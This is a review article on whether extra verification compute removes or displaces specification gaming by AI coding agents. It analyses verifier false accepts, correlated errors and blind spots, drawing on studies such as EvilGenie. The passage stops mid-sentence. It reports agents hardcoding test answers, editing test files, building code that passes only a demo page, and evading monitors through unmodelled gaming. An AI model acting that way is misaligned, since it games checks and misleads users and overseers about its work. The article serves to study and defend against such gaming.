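# Does extra verification compute remove specification gaming in code, or move it elsewhere?

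## Wrong code that passes its tests, and the ways of checking it

A coding agent is an AI system that writes software largely on its own, editing files, running programs and revising its work until it declares the task done. People usually accept the result if it passes a suite of automated tests, each of which runs the code on some input and compares the output with an expected answer. A suite covers only a few of the inputs a program will receive, so code can pass every test and still violate the specification, the description of what it should do. The agent may have made an ordinary mistake, or it may have written code that fits the tests without doing the task, which researchers call specification gaming. Developers can use more computing power to check the code, by adding reviews and tests or by generating more candidate programs to compare. It is still unclear whether this removes gaming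 or pushes it into forms that are harder to see.

### A leap-year function

One example is a function that checks whether a year is a leap year. In the Gregorian calendar, leap years are divisible by 4, except that a century year must also be divisible by 400, so 2000 was a leap year but 1900 was not. The test suite checks three years: 2000 (yes), 2023 (no) and 2024 (yes).

One agent writes a leap-year program that returns yes whenever the year is divisible by 4. It passes all three tests but wrongly returns yes for 1900, a mistake someone might make after forgetting the rule about centuries. Another agent writes a lookup table that returns yes for 2000 and 2024 and no for everything else. It also passes, but it contains no calendar rule and will give the wrong answer for 2028.

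If 1900 is added as a held-out test, meaning one that the agents never see and that serves only to judge the finished code, the honest program fails it and the lookup table passes by luck. Anyone who took a held-out failure as proof of gaming would accuse the wrong agent. If the held-out test is 2028 instead, the honest program passes and the lookup table fails. A held-out test can show that code is wrong, but not how it came to be wrong.

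Real submissions are mixed in the same way. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) gave three commercial coding agents 154 hard programming-contest problems and held back up to 30% of each problem's tests. Fourteen submissions passed every visible test but failed at least one held-out test. Human reviewers classed seven of these as gaming and three as heuristics, structured guesses that work on many of the test inputs without solving the problem. The other four were honest attempts that failed, three because their algorithms were too slow and one because it missed an edge case. The held-out tests also failed to catch three other heuristic programs, all from Anthropic's Claude Code, which passed every one of them.

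The usual summary number is the visible-to-held-out gap, a measure that Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, introduced as a gauge of gaming:

$$\text{gap} = \text{pass rate on visible tests} - \text{pass rate on held-out tests}$$

With 1900 and 2028 as the held-out tests, the mistaken leap-year program and the gamed lookup table both score 100% on the visible suite and 50% on the held-out one, a gap of 50 points. With 1900 alone, the lookup table has no gap. *Who Verifies the Builder?* (Sion and April, 2026) defines the gap differently, comparing the probability of passing the whole visible suite with the probability of passing the whole hidden one. By that formula both programs have a gap of 100 points, so figures from studies that use different formulas aren't directly comparable.

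### False accepts, false rejects and gaming

The generator is the model or agent that writes the code. The verifier is whatever accepts, rejects or scores that code, such as a test suite, a model acting as reviewer, a trained scorer or a proof checker. A verifier makes a false accept when it passes wrong code, as the three leap-year tests did twice, and a false reject when it rejects correct code. *The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, 2026) describes a false reject from a real dataset in which a test requires an output message containing a typo, and so fails programs that work.

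When a faulty test rejects correct code, gaming may be the only way to pass. Nine of the problems in *EvilGenie* had tests that rejected valid answers or contradicted the problem statement. Codex, OpenAI's agent, hardcoded answers on four of those nine and on one of the other 145.

*The Verification Horizon* treats gaming as a special case of the false accept, in which the agent actively exploits a weakness. This is nearly right, but an agent sometimes games the tests and still submits correct code. Gomez (2026), in *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?*, ran eight models on the same nine faulty problems and found 95 runs in which the agent edited the test files. The submitted program was correct in 70 of them. Gomez counts every edit as gaming, whatever the outcome, though someone else might call many of them repairs. NIST, the US standards agency, holds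 that an unintended solution spoils the measurement in a model evaluation whether or not the model understood that it was breaking a rule.

In general, specification gaming means satisfying the letter of a check without doing the task that the check stands for. Many authors call it reward hacking, and *AI Finds A Way* (2026) uses the two names as synonyms. The second name fits best where training has taught or reinforced the behaviour. In code, the main forms are these:

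- Special-casing: the code recognises particular test inputs and returns the expected answers.
- Editing the tests: the agent changes, weakens or skips tests, or alters their expected answers.
- Manipulating the evaluator: the agent interferes with the software that runs the tests or records the results.
- Retrieving the answer: the agent finds an existing solution when the task was to work one out.
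- Delivering something else: the agent hands over work that scores well and is not what the user requested.

Hamin and Edelman, in *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, use two coarser groups: solution contamination, where the agent retrieves the answer, and grader gaming, where it exploits the scoring. Different kinds of cheating need different fixes. More test cases will expose a lookup table, but they won't stop an agent that can edit the tests or find the solution online.

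Delivering something other than what was requested is the form that is hardest to detect from a test score. In *Building to the Test*, Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz (2026) asked two agents to rebuild an interactive data table as a reusable software library. Their 222 tests ran against a demonstration page that was supposed to use the library. The agents had access to the tests in 12 runs. In seven of these, at least one of four audited components worked only inside the demonstration page, and the library's own version was unused or missing. All seven runs passed 221 or 222 of the tests. Ma and colleagues decline to call this reward hacking because the tests were accurate and the agents never saw the test code, but it still satisfies the letter of the check without completing the task.

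### What extra checking can consist of

Verification compute is compute used to check code. It can be used to run more review passes, verifiers or tests, or to compare more candidates. These uses differ in who sees the results and whether the generator can try again.

In self-critique, the generator reviews its own code and revises it, for as many rounds as the budget allows. This is easy to set up, but whatever misled the generator when it wrote the code is probably still present when it reviews the code.

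A separate reviewer is either a different model or a fresh copy of the generator. It can act as a gate, where the system discards rejected code and may give the generator no feedback. It can also send its objections back to the generator for another attempt. Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) tested both self-review and a separate gate in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*. Reviewers vary in how separate they are from the generator. Sion and April ask whether the reviewer shares the generator's conversation or underlying model, whether the generator's control loop can start and stop the reviewer, and whether the reviewer benefits when the code passes.

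Search over candidates uses the compute to compare programs. In best-of-N, the generator writes N programs and the system keeps the one that the verifier scores highest. The generator never sees the scores, so it can't adjust later attempts in response to them. Other search methods give the generator a promising program with its test results and ask it to improve the program, so every round is a retry with feedback.

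Stronger checks replace or extend the verifier itself, with a larger test suite, hidden tests, an evaluator that the agent cannot alter, or a mathematical proof that the code meets a formal specification. The arrangements vary most in this group. A hidden suite may run once, after the agent has finished, so the agent sees no verdict and gets no second try. Ma and colleagues instead let their agents run the suite at will and see each test's name and result, but not its code. Sion and April propose an intermediate arrangement in which the builder receives a reproducible example of each failure, but never the tests, and has a limited number of rounds for repairs. A test that an agent can run repeatedly while it works is a visible test for most purposes, even if the agent cannot read it.

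Repeating a check has a limit, which the leap-year function also shows. Suppose the agent that believes every fourth year is a leap year writes its own test for 1900. It will set the expected answer to yes, and the program will pass because the same misreading produced both the program and the test. A generator and a verifier have correlated errors when they go wrong on the same cases more often than they would by chance. Two verifiers can also have correlated errors. The extreme case is a blind spot, a class of wrong code that a verifier accepts however many times it checks. Twenty more reviews by an agent with this belief would not catch the 1900 error.

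### How the remaining failures can become subtler

After a new check is added, the gaming that still gets through may look subtler than before. This can happen in three ways, which call for different responses.

Selection can make subtle gaming a larger share of the gaming that remains, even if the agent's behaviour hasn't changed. Suppose an agent writes 100 programs, 15 with crude gaming and 5 with subtle gaming, and a reviewer rejects 14 of the crude ones and 1 of the subtle ones. Subtle cases rise from a quarter of all gaming to four-fifths of what is left, although their number falls from five to four.

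Gomez's runs show that one type of gaming can become less common even as its share of all gaming rises. Agents received a written policy against gaming and a tool for reporting faulty tests, rather than a verifier. Gamed runs fell from 85 to 19, out of 360 in each condition. The number of test-file edits fell from 35 to 15, but their share of the gaming rose from 41% to 79%, so the percentages alone would suggest that the agents had switched to tampering.

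An agent that gets another try after a rejection can also change tactics within the session, without any training. *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (2024) describes how this happens when models revise their work against an evaluator's score. The score keeps rising while the real quality stalls or drops, because each revision optimises for an imperfect evaluator. The effect was weaker with GPT-4 than with GPT-3.5, both long superseded.

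Finally, models can adapt to the verifier during training. When the reward depends on the verifier's verdict, training reinforces any wrong code the verifier accepts. Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, trained open-weight models on coding problems with deliberately flawed tests. When they blocked some of the exploits, the models switched to ones that still earned reward.

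Displacement occurs when a check reduces one form of gaming while another rises in number, not only in share. Either sort of adaptation can produce it, but selection cannot, because a filter only removes programs from an existing set. Cases have to be counted per attempt because, if the agent replaces its rejected programs, the replacements will include new subtle cases. If the reviewer catches hardly any of these, the number delivered can exceed the original five without any change of tactics.

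### Data that would tell the outcomes apart

| Outcome | Gaming attempts, counted before any verdict | Gamed code that gets through |
|---|---|---|
| Gaming stops (removal) | Fall, with no rise in another form | Falls |
| Gaming is caught (detection) | Stay about level | Falls, while rejections rise |
| Gaming changes form (displacement) | Fall in one form and rise in another | Falls in the checked form and may rise in the other |

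A pass rate isn't enough to fill in this table. A study needs the rejected drafts as well as the accepted ones, and it has to sort them by form under the same rules with and without the check. *The Verification Horizon* partly does this by reporting separately how often agents trigger a behaviour monitor, how often they trigger it and pass the tests, and how often they pass without triggering it. But the paper uses the same monitor to set penalties in training, so gaming outside the monitor's list of patterns would count as clean.

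Hu and colleagues use a stricter rule for individual programs, counting one as gaming only if it contains a known exploit, passes the ordinary tests and fails a second evaluator that blocks the exploit. Each sign alone could mislead, since exploit code may never run and an honest program may fail the second evaluator for unrelated reasons. The rule misses special-casing, because the second evaluator uses the same test inputs, so a program with memorised answers passes both. Two of their trained models wrote such programs.

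*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) reports results consistent with the removal of specification gaming. After its test environment was hardened against tampering, exploits fell from 6.5% of runs to 0.8%, while task success barely changed (83.2% versus 82.8%). The drop covers only the exploits that the benchmark counts.

Gomez also looked for gaming that had moved somewhere less visible. The number of runs with heuristic programs that did not already count as gaming rose from about 17 to about 31. But gaming and heuristics together still fell by about half, from 28.3% of runs to 13.9%, so displacement can account for only a small part of the drop in gaming. The extra heuristics might be a milder form of gaming, or the best guesses of agents that would otherwise have cheated. With only nine problems, the increase could also be due to chance.

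When Beigi and colleagues switched their models to an accurate reward, visible gaming fell, but it came back quickly when they restored the flawed tests, so the models had kept the ability to game them.

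## What theory predicts for imperfect checkers

The simplest way to use extra compute is to let an agent write programs until one passes the tests. *The Limits of Inference Scaling through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) showed that tests that sometimes pass wrong code limit what this can achieve. Suppose each attempt has probability $c$ of being correct and passing, and probability $f$ of being wrong and passing. Otherwise the tests reject it, and the agent starts again from scratch.

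The loop delivers a correct program on attempt $j$ if the tests reject the first $j-1$ attempts and the next one is correct, which has probability $(1-c-f)^{j-1}c$. Adding these up over $N$ attempts gives

$$P(\text{correct program delivered}) = \frac{c}{c+f}\left(1-(1-c-f)^N\right)$$

Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, proves a more general version that covers several generators. The probability of delivering a wrong program has the same form, with $f$ in the numerator. Only the part in brackets depends on $N$, so a delivered program is correct with probability $c/(c+f)$, regardless of the limit on attempts.

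With $c = 0.20$ and $f = 0.05$, that probability is 80%. On a harder task, with $c = 0.01$ and the same $f$, it is 17%.

| Attempts allowed | Easier task: correct / wrong / nothing delivered | Harder task: correct / wrong / nothing delivered |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% / 5% / 75% | 1% / 5% / 94% |
| 10 | 75% / 19% / 6% | 8% / 38% / 54% |
| 100 | 80% / 20% / 0% | 17% / 83% / 0.2% |

More attempts make the user less likely to get nothing, but on the harder task they produce five wrong programs for every correct one.

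Best-of-N has a similar limit when the verifier gives scores. Iyengar shows that with enough candidates, the selected program comes from the very top of the score range, so its chance of being correct approaches the share of correct programs there. If programs that exploit the scorer dominate the top, a larger N makes the result worse. *ROC-n-reroll* (Dorner, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proves that best-of-N and resampling converge to the same accuracy with unlimited compute. It also shows that results at small budgets generally can't predict results at large ones.

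### Why more attempts can make things worse

Stroebl and colleagues tested their argument on HumanEval and MBPP, two sets of short Python exercises. They used the original tests as the verifier, then ran the programs that passed through much larger test suites. The models included GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 and Code Llama, all long superseded, so the numbers are now mostly of historical interest. Programs that passed the original tests were more often wrong when they came from weaker models. For many of these models, this happened so often that unlimited resampling could not match a single attempt by GPT-4o.

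Much of this came from exercises with poor tests. The researchers also read ten of the wrong programs that had passed, and found faulty logic, missed edge cases and code that was too slow. One function was supposed to return the positive numbers in a list but also cut off their decimals, an error that tests using only whole numbers would miss. These look like honest mistakes. The ceiling applies to them as well as to gaming, since the formula depends only on how often wrong code passes.

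They then gave a correct program 1 point, deducted between 0 and 8 points for a wrong one, and gave 0 for delivering nothing. Compute carried no penalty. The best limit on attempts was often below ten. With a 4-point penalty for a wrong program, it was five or fewer for all four Llama 3.1 and Code Llama models they compared. When the penalty was high enough, the best choice was to make no attempts.

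If $c$ and $f$ were the same for every task, an attempt worth making once would always be worth making again. Limiting the number of attempts makes sense because tasks differ, and the easy ones tend to pass first, leaving mostly hard ones for later attempts. Stroebl and colleagues modeled this using values from Llama 3.1 8B on HumanEval, where 58% of tasks are easy. Llama solves the easy tasks 87% of the time and the hard ones 13% of the time, and the tests accept a quarter of wrong programs. With these values, about 16% of the programs that pass on the first attempt are wrong. Most easy tasks have passed by then, so the share of passing programs that are wrong rises to 42% on the second attempt and 58% on the third. If the harm from a wrong program equals the benefit from a correct one, the agent should stop after two attempts.

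The effect was weaker in the Code Llama and Command families, where the share of wrong code rose slowly and the best limit was much higher when the penalty for errors was low. The researchers could not explain the difference.

Whether stronger generators make checking easier depends on which error rate is measured. Stroebl and colleagues measured the share of passing programs that are wrong, which falls as models improve. Iyengar used the same HumanEval samples to measure the share of wrong programs that pass, which rose from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B, a small early model, to 31% for GPT-4o.

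A stronger model's accepted code can be more reliable overall even if each of its errors is more likely to pass the tests. Suppose a weak model writes 1,000 programs, of which 900 are wrong, and 3% of the wrong ones pass. The tests then accept 27 wrong programs alongside 100 correct ones, so 21% of the accepted code is wrong. Suppose a strong model also writes 1,000 programs, but only 100 are wrong, and 30% of those pass. The tests then accept 30 wrong programs alongside 900 correct ones, so about 3% of the accepted code is wrong. In *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots*, Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026) found the same tendency for a stronger model's errors to be accepted more often in mathematics, where a fixed verifier accepted 12% of a very small model's wrong answers and 55% of a much larger one's.

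### Several checks that must all accept

Developers can also check each program more often. Suppose a program goes through only if $k$ checks all accept it, and assume for now that no check ever rejects correct code. Let $p$ be the share of programs that are correct before checking. If each check accepts a wrong program with probability $\alpha$, independently of the others, all $k$ accept it with probability $\alpha^k$. By Bayes' rule, the share of accepted programs that are correct is

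$$r_k = \frac{p}{p + (1-p)\,\alpha^k}$$

In *Odds Law* (Aksu, 2026), each independent check multiplies the odds that an accepted program is correct by the true-accept rate divided by the false-accept rate. With $p = 0.5$ and $\alpha = 0.3$, that factor is 3.3, and five checks bring the share of correct code to 99.8%. The remaining error shrinks exponentially with the number of checks, so near-perfect reliability seems to require only a few.

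The weak point is independence. Some wrong programs fool a reviewer almost every time and others almost never do. Han (2026), in *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses*, therefore lets $\alpha$ vary from one wrong program to the next. The probability that all $k$ checks accept a randomly chosen wrong program is then the average of $\alpha^k$, written $E[\alpha^k]$, and the formula becomes

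$$r_k = \frac{p}{p + (1-p)\,E[\alpha^k]}$$

When a reviewer's false-accept rate varies across wrong programs, repeated reviews pass more of them than the average rate implies. Suppose that for half of all wrong programs, a reviewer has a 60% chance of accepting each one, and that it never accepts the other half. Its average false-accept rate is 30%, and squaring that suggests 9% of wrong programs would pass two reviews. But if the two reviews of each program are independent, 36% of the first half pass both, which is 18% of all wrong programs.

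Han summarises the variation as the correlation between two verdicts on the same wrong program:

$$\rho = \frac{\text{Var}(\alpha)}{\bar\alpha\,(1-\bar\alpha)}$$

Here $\bar\alpha$ is the average false-accept rate. A correlation of 0 gives Aksu's law. At a correlation of 1, each wrong program either always passes or always fails, so a second check adds nothing. Han's main example sets $p = 0.5$, $\bar\alpha = 0.3$ and $\rho = 0.3$, with $\alpha$ following a beta distribution, which covers values between 0 and 1.

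| Checks | Correct share if errors are independent | Correct share with correlation 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76.9% | 76.9% |
| 2 | 91.7% | 86.7% |
| 3 | 97.4% | 91.3% |
| 5 | 99.8% | 95.3% |
| 10 | 99.9994% | 98.2% |

The two columns agree for a single check, so one round of reviews would not reveal the problem. The independence formula understates the error rate 20-fold at five checks and about 3,000-fold at ten.

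The reason is that each check changes the mix of wrong programs that reaches the next one. The first check accepts 30% of ordinary wrong programs. Those it accepts are disproportionately the convincing ones, so the second check accepts 51% of the wrong programs that reach it, and the tenth accepts 86%. Extra checks still help in this example, but slowly. Going from ten checks to twenty reduces the wrong share from 1.8% to about 0.6%.

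### The ceiling set by blind spots

Suppose now that the reviewer accepts some wrong programs every time. Call their share of all wrong programs $B$. As checks accumulate, every other wrong program is eventually rejected and $E[\alpha^k]$ falls towards $B$ but no further. The share of correct code therefore approaches

$$r_\infty = \frac{p}{p + (1-p)\,B}$$

If half of 200 programs are correct and a reviewer has a blind spot covering 10% of the wrong ones, unlimited reviews remove 90 wrong programs and leave 100 correct and 10 wrong. More reviews therefore cannot raise the share of correct programs above 100/110, or 91%. With the same blind spot, this ceiling is 53% if only 10% of the generator's programs are correct, and 99% if 90% are.

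This is the resampling ceiling again, with $c = p$ and $f = (1-p)B$. Unlike resampling, more checks can lower $f$, but only until the blind spot is all that is left. Regenerating the rejected programs doesn't help either, because the reviewer will also accept any new program that falls into the blind spot. Looking up 1900 in a calendar, by contrast, would expose the leap-year error. Han therefore recommends using a different kind of check, such as another model family or an outside source of evidence, once correlation is high.

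A blind spot, where a reviewer always accepts a wrong program, is hard to distinguish from a very weak spot, where it almost always does. Han simulated one reviewer that always accepted 10% of the wrong programs and another that accepted the same 10% with probability 0.97. Their ceilings are 91% and 100%, but their verdicts looked nearly identical with five reviews per program, and the difference only became clear at fifty. The difference may not matter much in practice, since a program that passes 97% of the time still has a better than even chance of passing twenty reviews in a row.

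### When checks reject correct code

Real checkers also reject correct code, and this can make an added check harmful in two ways.

Extra verification can reduce the amount of correct code delivered. If a reviewer accepts correct programs 90% of the time, independently on each pass, only 35% of them will be accepted on all ten passes. Iyengar reports that on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark built from actual software issues, an agent resolved 32.5% of the issues with one attempt each, but only 25.1% when a model-based verifier filtered those attempts. The verifier rejected correct patches, and the agent had no second try. A planning method that Iyengar fitted to earlier results used no filter for a single attempt, a lenient one for two attempts and a stricter one for four or more.

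More surprisingly, extra checks can also lower the quality of the code that passes. Let $\beta$ be the probability that a check accepts a given correct program, and let it vary between programs too. The odds that an accepted program is correct are then

$$\frac{r_k}{1-r_k} = \frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{E[\beta^k]}{E[\alpha^k]}$$

Another check improves the odds that a remaining program is correct only if it accepts correct programs more often than wrong ones among those that have passed so far. This is usually true at first. But as checks accumulate, the wrong programs that remain are increasingly those that nearly always pass, while many correct ones may still have a real chance of being rejected by each check.

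In Han's example, half the programs are correct at the start, and a check accepts on average 67% of correct programs and 30% of wrong ones. The share of accepted programs that are correct rises to 69% after one check and 78.7% after five, then falls to 75% after ten and 62% after twenty. If the checks erred independently, it would be close to 100% by then. The share falls after the fifth check because later checks accept wrong programs at a higher rate than correct ones. The fifth check accepts 75.0% of the correct programs that reach it and 74.2% of the wrong ones, but the sixth accepts 76.5% of the correct programs and 77.7% of the wrong ones.

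Han remarks that if the system regenerates whatever it rejects, the only effect of false rejects is lower throughput. This conflicts with Han's own equation above. A retry loop returns whatever passes the checks, and if only 62% of the code that passes is correct, retrying produces more code of the same quality.

Requiring only a majority of checks to accept would reduce false rejects, but it would also make wrong answers more likely to pass if a single check usually accepts them. Iyengar constructs a case where a reviewer has a 75% chance of accepting each of 60% of the wrong answers, and a 5% chance of accepting each of the rest. A single check accepts 47% of the wrong answers on average, and a majority vote of a very large panel accepts 60%. If 40% of all answers are correct and the panel accepts no more of them than a single check does, the correct share of accepted answers drops from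 56% to 50%.

Extra votes from real model judges can help on one task and make little difference on another. In Iyengar's comparison, taking nine votes instead of one gained essentially nothing on a set of mathematics problems but up to 4.8 percentage points on GPQA, a set of hard science questions.

### Crude and subtle programs

In theory, repeated reviews can also quickly raise the share of subtle gaming through selection alone. Suppose an agent has written 100 wrong programs by gaming the tests. A reviewer has a 10% chance of accepting each of the 80 crude programs and a 90% chance of accepting each of the 20 subtle ones. Each review is an independent judgement, and a program must survive all of them.

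| Review passes | Crude programs left | Subtle programs left | Total left | Subtle share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80 | 20 | 100 | 20% |
| 1 | 8 | 18 | 26 | 69% |
| 2 | 0.8 | 16.2 | 17 | 95% |
| 3 | 0.1 | 14.6 | 14.7 | 99% |

After three passes, about 15 of the 100 programs remain, nearly all of them subtle. The average false-accept rate is 26%, so the independence formula would give fewer than two. This is Han's effect with two kinds of wrong program instead of a smooth curve.

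The agent wrote no subtle programs in response to the reviews, and the number of subtle programs fell from 20 to 15, so this is selection and not displacement. Someone who inspected only the delivered code might still conclude that the agent had learned to hide its gaming.

Retries make this harder to see. Suppose the same agent works on 200 equally difficult tasks, and half of its attempts are correct, 40% are crude gaming and 10% are subtle gaming. Without review, it delivers 100 correct programs, 80 crude ones and 20 subtle ones. Now suppose its code must pass the three reviews, which never reject correct code, and the agent retries until something gets through. It makes about 349 attempts and delivers 174 correct programs, almost no crude ones and 25 subtle ones. It delivers a quarter more subtle programs than before, although it still games subtly on one attempt in ten. The user is better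 off overall, because the number of wrong programs falls from 100 to about 26, but somewhat worse off for the kind that is hard to spot.

Comparing first attempts with later ones can mislead, even when a study counts every attempt. Harder tasks are more likely to reach a second attempt, as in Stroebl and colleagues' model, and an agent may game more subtly on hard tasks for reasons unrelated to the rejection. A better comparison would use the same tasks in two conditions, showing the agent its rejection in one and having it start over with no knowledge of the first attempt in the other.

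### How far the assumptions hold

Han treats verdicts as exchangeable, meaning that every check has the same probability of accepting a given program and that, once this probability is fixed, one verdict doesn't influence the next. This assumption is reasonable when one model gives several separate reviews with some randomness in its answers. It doesn't suit reviewers who read each other's comments, since an early approval could sway the rest. Rerunning an ordinary test suite is an extreme case because it gives the same result, so the correlation is 1 and the first run provides all the benefit.

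Exchangeability also fails when the checks are of different kinds. Suppose two reviewers each have a blind spot covering 10% of wrong programs, and half of all programs are correct. If both miss the same programs, the ceiling is 91% however often they review. If their blind spots are unrelated, only 1% of wrong programs fall into both, and the ceiling rises to 99%. If the blind spots don't overlap, the ceiling is 100%. Han acknowledges that the recommended remedy, a different kind of checker, falls outside the model, which gives each program a single acceptance probability and so can't represent reviewers with different weaknesses.

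The numbers in Han's tables come from chosen values, not from coding agents, and Han validated the method only on synthetic data. In one test, Han simulated 4,000 cases, estimated the correlation from eight verdicts on each, and predicted that 95.4% of code accepted by five checks would be correct, against a true value of 95.3%. The simulated data followed the same beta model that Han fitted to them, so the test shows that the estimation works but not that real reviewers behave this way. Even without the beta model, any variation in $\alpha$ makes the independence formula too optimistic from the second check onwards, and any blind spot creates a ceiling if the verdicts are exchangeable. The size of these effects has to be measured.

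Iyengar's work partly tests the theory on real verdicts, though it uses majority votes on science questions rather than unanimous reviews of code. Iyengar gave each candidate answer its own acceptance probability, much as Han does, and forecast the gain on GPQA from using nine votes instead of one. With 16 candidates per question, the forecast and actual gains were both 3.3 points. The forecast was accurate only when it kept each question's candidates and verdicts together. Pooling the judges' error rates across questions gave a forecast of 7.3 points, because the judges' accuracy varied with question difficulty.

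All of these calculations also assume that the generator doesn't react to checking. It writes each kind of program with a fixed probability, and checking only decides which programs survive. Displacement is impossible under that assumption, so we can't use the formulas to estimate how likely it is. We can use them as a baseline, because a change in the kinds of program the agent writes for the same tasks would be evidence of something more than selection.

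Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, model a generator that does react. They adapt an economic theory about employees who neglect the parts of a job that nobody measures. An agent divides a fixed amount of effort among several aspects of quality, and an evaluator measures only some of them. The agent partly shares the user's goals, so it gives the unmeasured aspects some weight, but less than the user would. Wang and Huang prove that it never puts more effort into these aspects than would be best for the user, and usually puts in less.

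A small example in their model illustrates a possible effect of adding a check. A user cares equally about correctness, security and speed, and quality in each grows with the square root of the effort spent on it. The agent gives measured aspects full weight and unmeasured ones half weight.

| What the evaluator measures | Effort on correctness | Effort on security | Effort on speed | Value to the user, as a share of the best possible |
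|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 67% | 17% | 17% | 94% |
| Correctness and security | 44% | 44% | 11% | 96% |
| All three | 33% | 33% | 33% | 100% |

Adding a security check makes the code more secure and more valuable to the user, but it also draws effort away from speed, which is still unmeasured. An agent could therefore shift its shortcuts elsewhere even though the check was worth adding. The example doesn't establish that coding agents do this. It assumes that the agent knows, or has learned in training, what the evaluator measures, and that its effort is fixed. A real agent might work longer instead. Neglecting speed is also less serious than writing code to fool a test.

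Wang and Huang also conjecture that a sufficiently capable agent would start to put effort into making its work harder to evaluate, so better checks might become less effective as agents improve. They support this with only a partial analysis.

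## How often generators and verifiers make the same mistakes

The results of the formulas for repeated checks depend on how correlated errors are in practice. The first large measurement of this correlation predates language models. Since the late 1970s, some engineers had hoped to make software reliable through N-version programming, in which several people write the same program separately and the system runs every version and uses the majority output. If the versions fail independently, two of them will rarely fail on the same input.

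### Twenty-seven programs from one specification

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested this assumption on code. Students at two universities wrote 27 programs from one specification for an anti-missile system, which had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. Every program had to pass 200 random tests. The tests differed for each program, because a common set would have tended to filter out shared faults. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on one million random inputs and compared their outputs with those of a trusted reference program.

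Six of the programs never failed, and 23 were correct on more than 99.9% of the inputs. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs. Independent failures would have produced about 127 such cases, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026), a blog post on the experiment. Eight programs failed together on two of the inputs.

Knight and Leveson found 45 faults, about half of which involved more than one program. Four programmers compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but not at the programs' limited precision. Others tested whether three points lie on a line by checking only for an angle of zero, forgetting that the angle can also be 180 degrees. A reviewer who forgot the same case would have approved that code, just as the agent in the leap-year example would approve its own test for 1900.

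Algirdas Avizienis, who had helped to propose N-version programming, and several of his former students blamed the result on a casual process that used student programmers, required no development standards and ran too few acceptance tests. In their own experiment at UCLA, six teams removed 82 faults before acceptance, and only one pair was identical. Knight and Leveson replied in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that counting identical faults doesn't test independence, because two different faults can make two programs fail on the same input. The UCLA group had not published the failure rates needed for such a test. A NASA-led group that included one of the critics later collected this data from 20 programs and also rejected the hypothesis that they failed independently.

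That account comes from one side of the dispute. But in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli, who also worked at NASA, likewise found the independence assumption problematic. They argued that no experiment could justify it at the very low failure rates required of life-critical software.

Voting still helped in the 1986 experiment. On average, a single program failed on about 700 inputs per million, while a majority vote of three programs failed on about 40. If the programs had failed independently at the same individual rates, the vote would have failed on about 1 per million.

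In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents and the original specification. They tried 69 combinations of agent, model and programming language, and 48 of the resulting programs passed the 200 acceptance tests. Of these, 27 never failed on the million inputs. At least two programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with 115 expected if failures were independent. Most of the faulty programs computed the circle that passes through three points where the specification called for the smallest circle that contains them. This error appeared in all three languages and in programs from several vendors' agents, though none of the accepted programs from OpenAI's Codex failed.

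Taking the majority vote of three programs reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131. Much of this gain came from outvoting one program that failed on 10,469 inputs. Without that program, the average for single programs would have been about 173. Voting did little against the circle error, because two programs that share it outvote a correct one.

### Errors that models miss in their own output

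A model may know enough to catch an error and still leave it alone because the error sits in its own answer. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, tested this mainly on mathematics. Tsui inserted the same mistake either into the model's half-finished answer or into the user's message, and recorded how often the model went on to reach the right result. If it recovers only from the user's mistake, lack of knowledge can't be the reason. The measure is

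$$1 - \frac{\text{accuracy after an error in the model's own answer}}{\text{accuracy after the same error in the user's message}}$$

Across 14 open-weight models that don't reason at length before answering, the rate of recovering from a mistake was on average 64.5% lower when the mistake was in the model's own answer than when the same mistake came from the user. At that rate, a model that recovered from 80% of the user's mistakes would recover from only 28% of its own. Adding the word "Wait" after the mistake reduced this gap, which Tsui calls a blind spot, by 89.3%. Tsui attributes the gap to training data, because ordinary instruction data contain almost no examples of a writer stopping to correct an error, while data from reasoning models contain many. The gap is therefore probably smaller in current models, most of which reason first.

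The 64.5% is a relative drop in accuracy on errors that Tsui inserted. Han misreads it as the share of self-generated errors that survive self-checking. Tsui also tested mistakes that models had made themselves, in mathematics and factual answers, and left uncorrected. When Tsui presented these mistakes as someone else's, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. The models may not have known enough to catch the others, and a fresh check by the same model can't supply missing knowledge.

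### Different models, same wrong answers

Using a different model as the verifier might help if the two models knew different things. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often models agree when both are wrong, using general multiple-choice questions. On one leaderboard with 71 models, two wrong models chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random. On another with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Some agreement above the random rate is expected, because some wrong options are more plausible than others. But agreement was higher between models from the same company, and also between more accurate models, even those from different companies. If more accurate models continue to agree more, using a verifier from a different company will help less as models improve.

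Shared errors can also explain part of self-preference, the tendency of model judges to overrate their own work or that of related models. Kim and colleagues used the answers of the most accurate model from each provider as the key for marking all the other models. These judges overrated models that were less accurate than themselves, especially those from the same provider. Each judge supplied only an answer key, so the style of an answer couldn't affect its mark. The judge marked wrong answers as correct because it had made the same mistakes. A code reviewer could overrate a related model's programs in the same way, whether or not it also favours their style.

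Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured what shared errors cost a panel of judges. Nine models from seven families decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, with the majority view of 100 people as the correct answer. Kohli converted the average correlation $\rho$ between the errors of $n$ judges into an equivalent number of independent votes:

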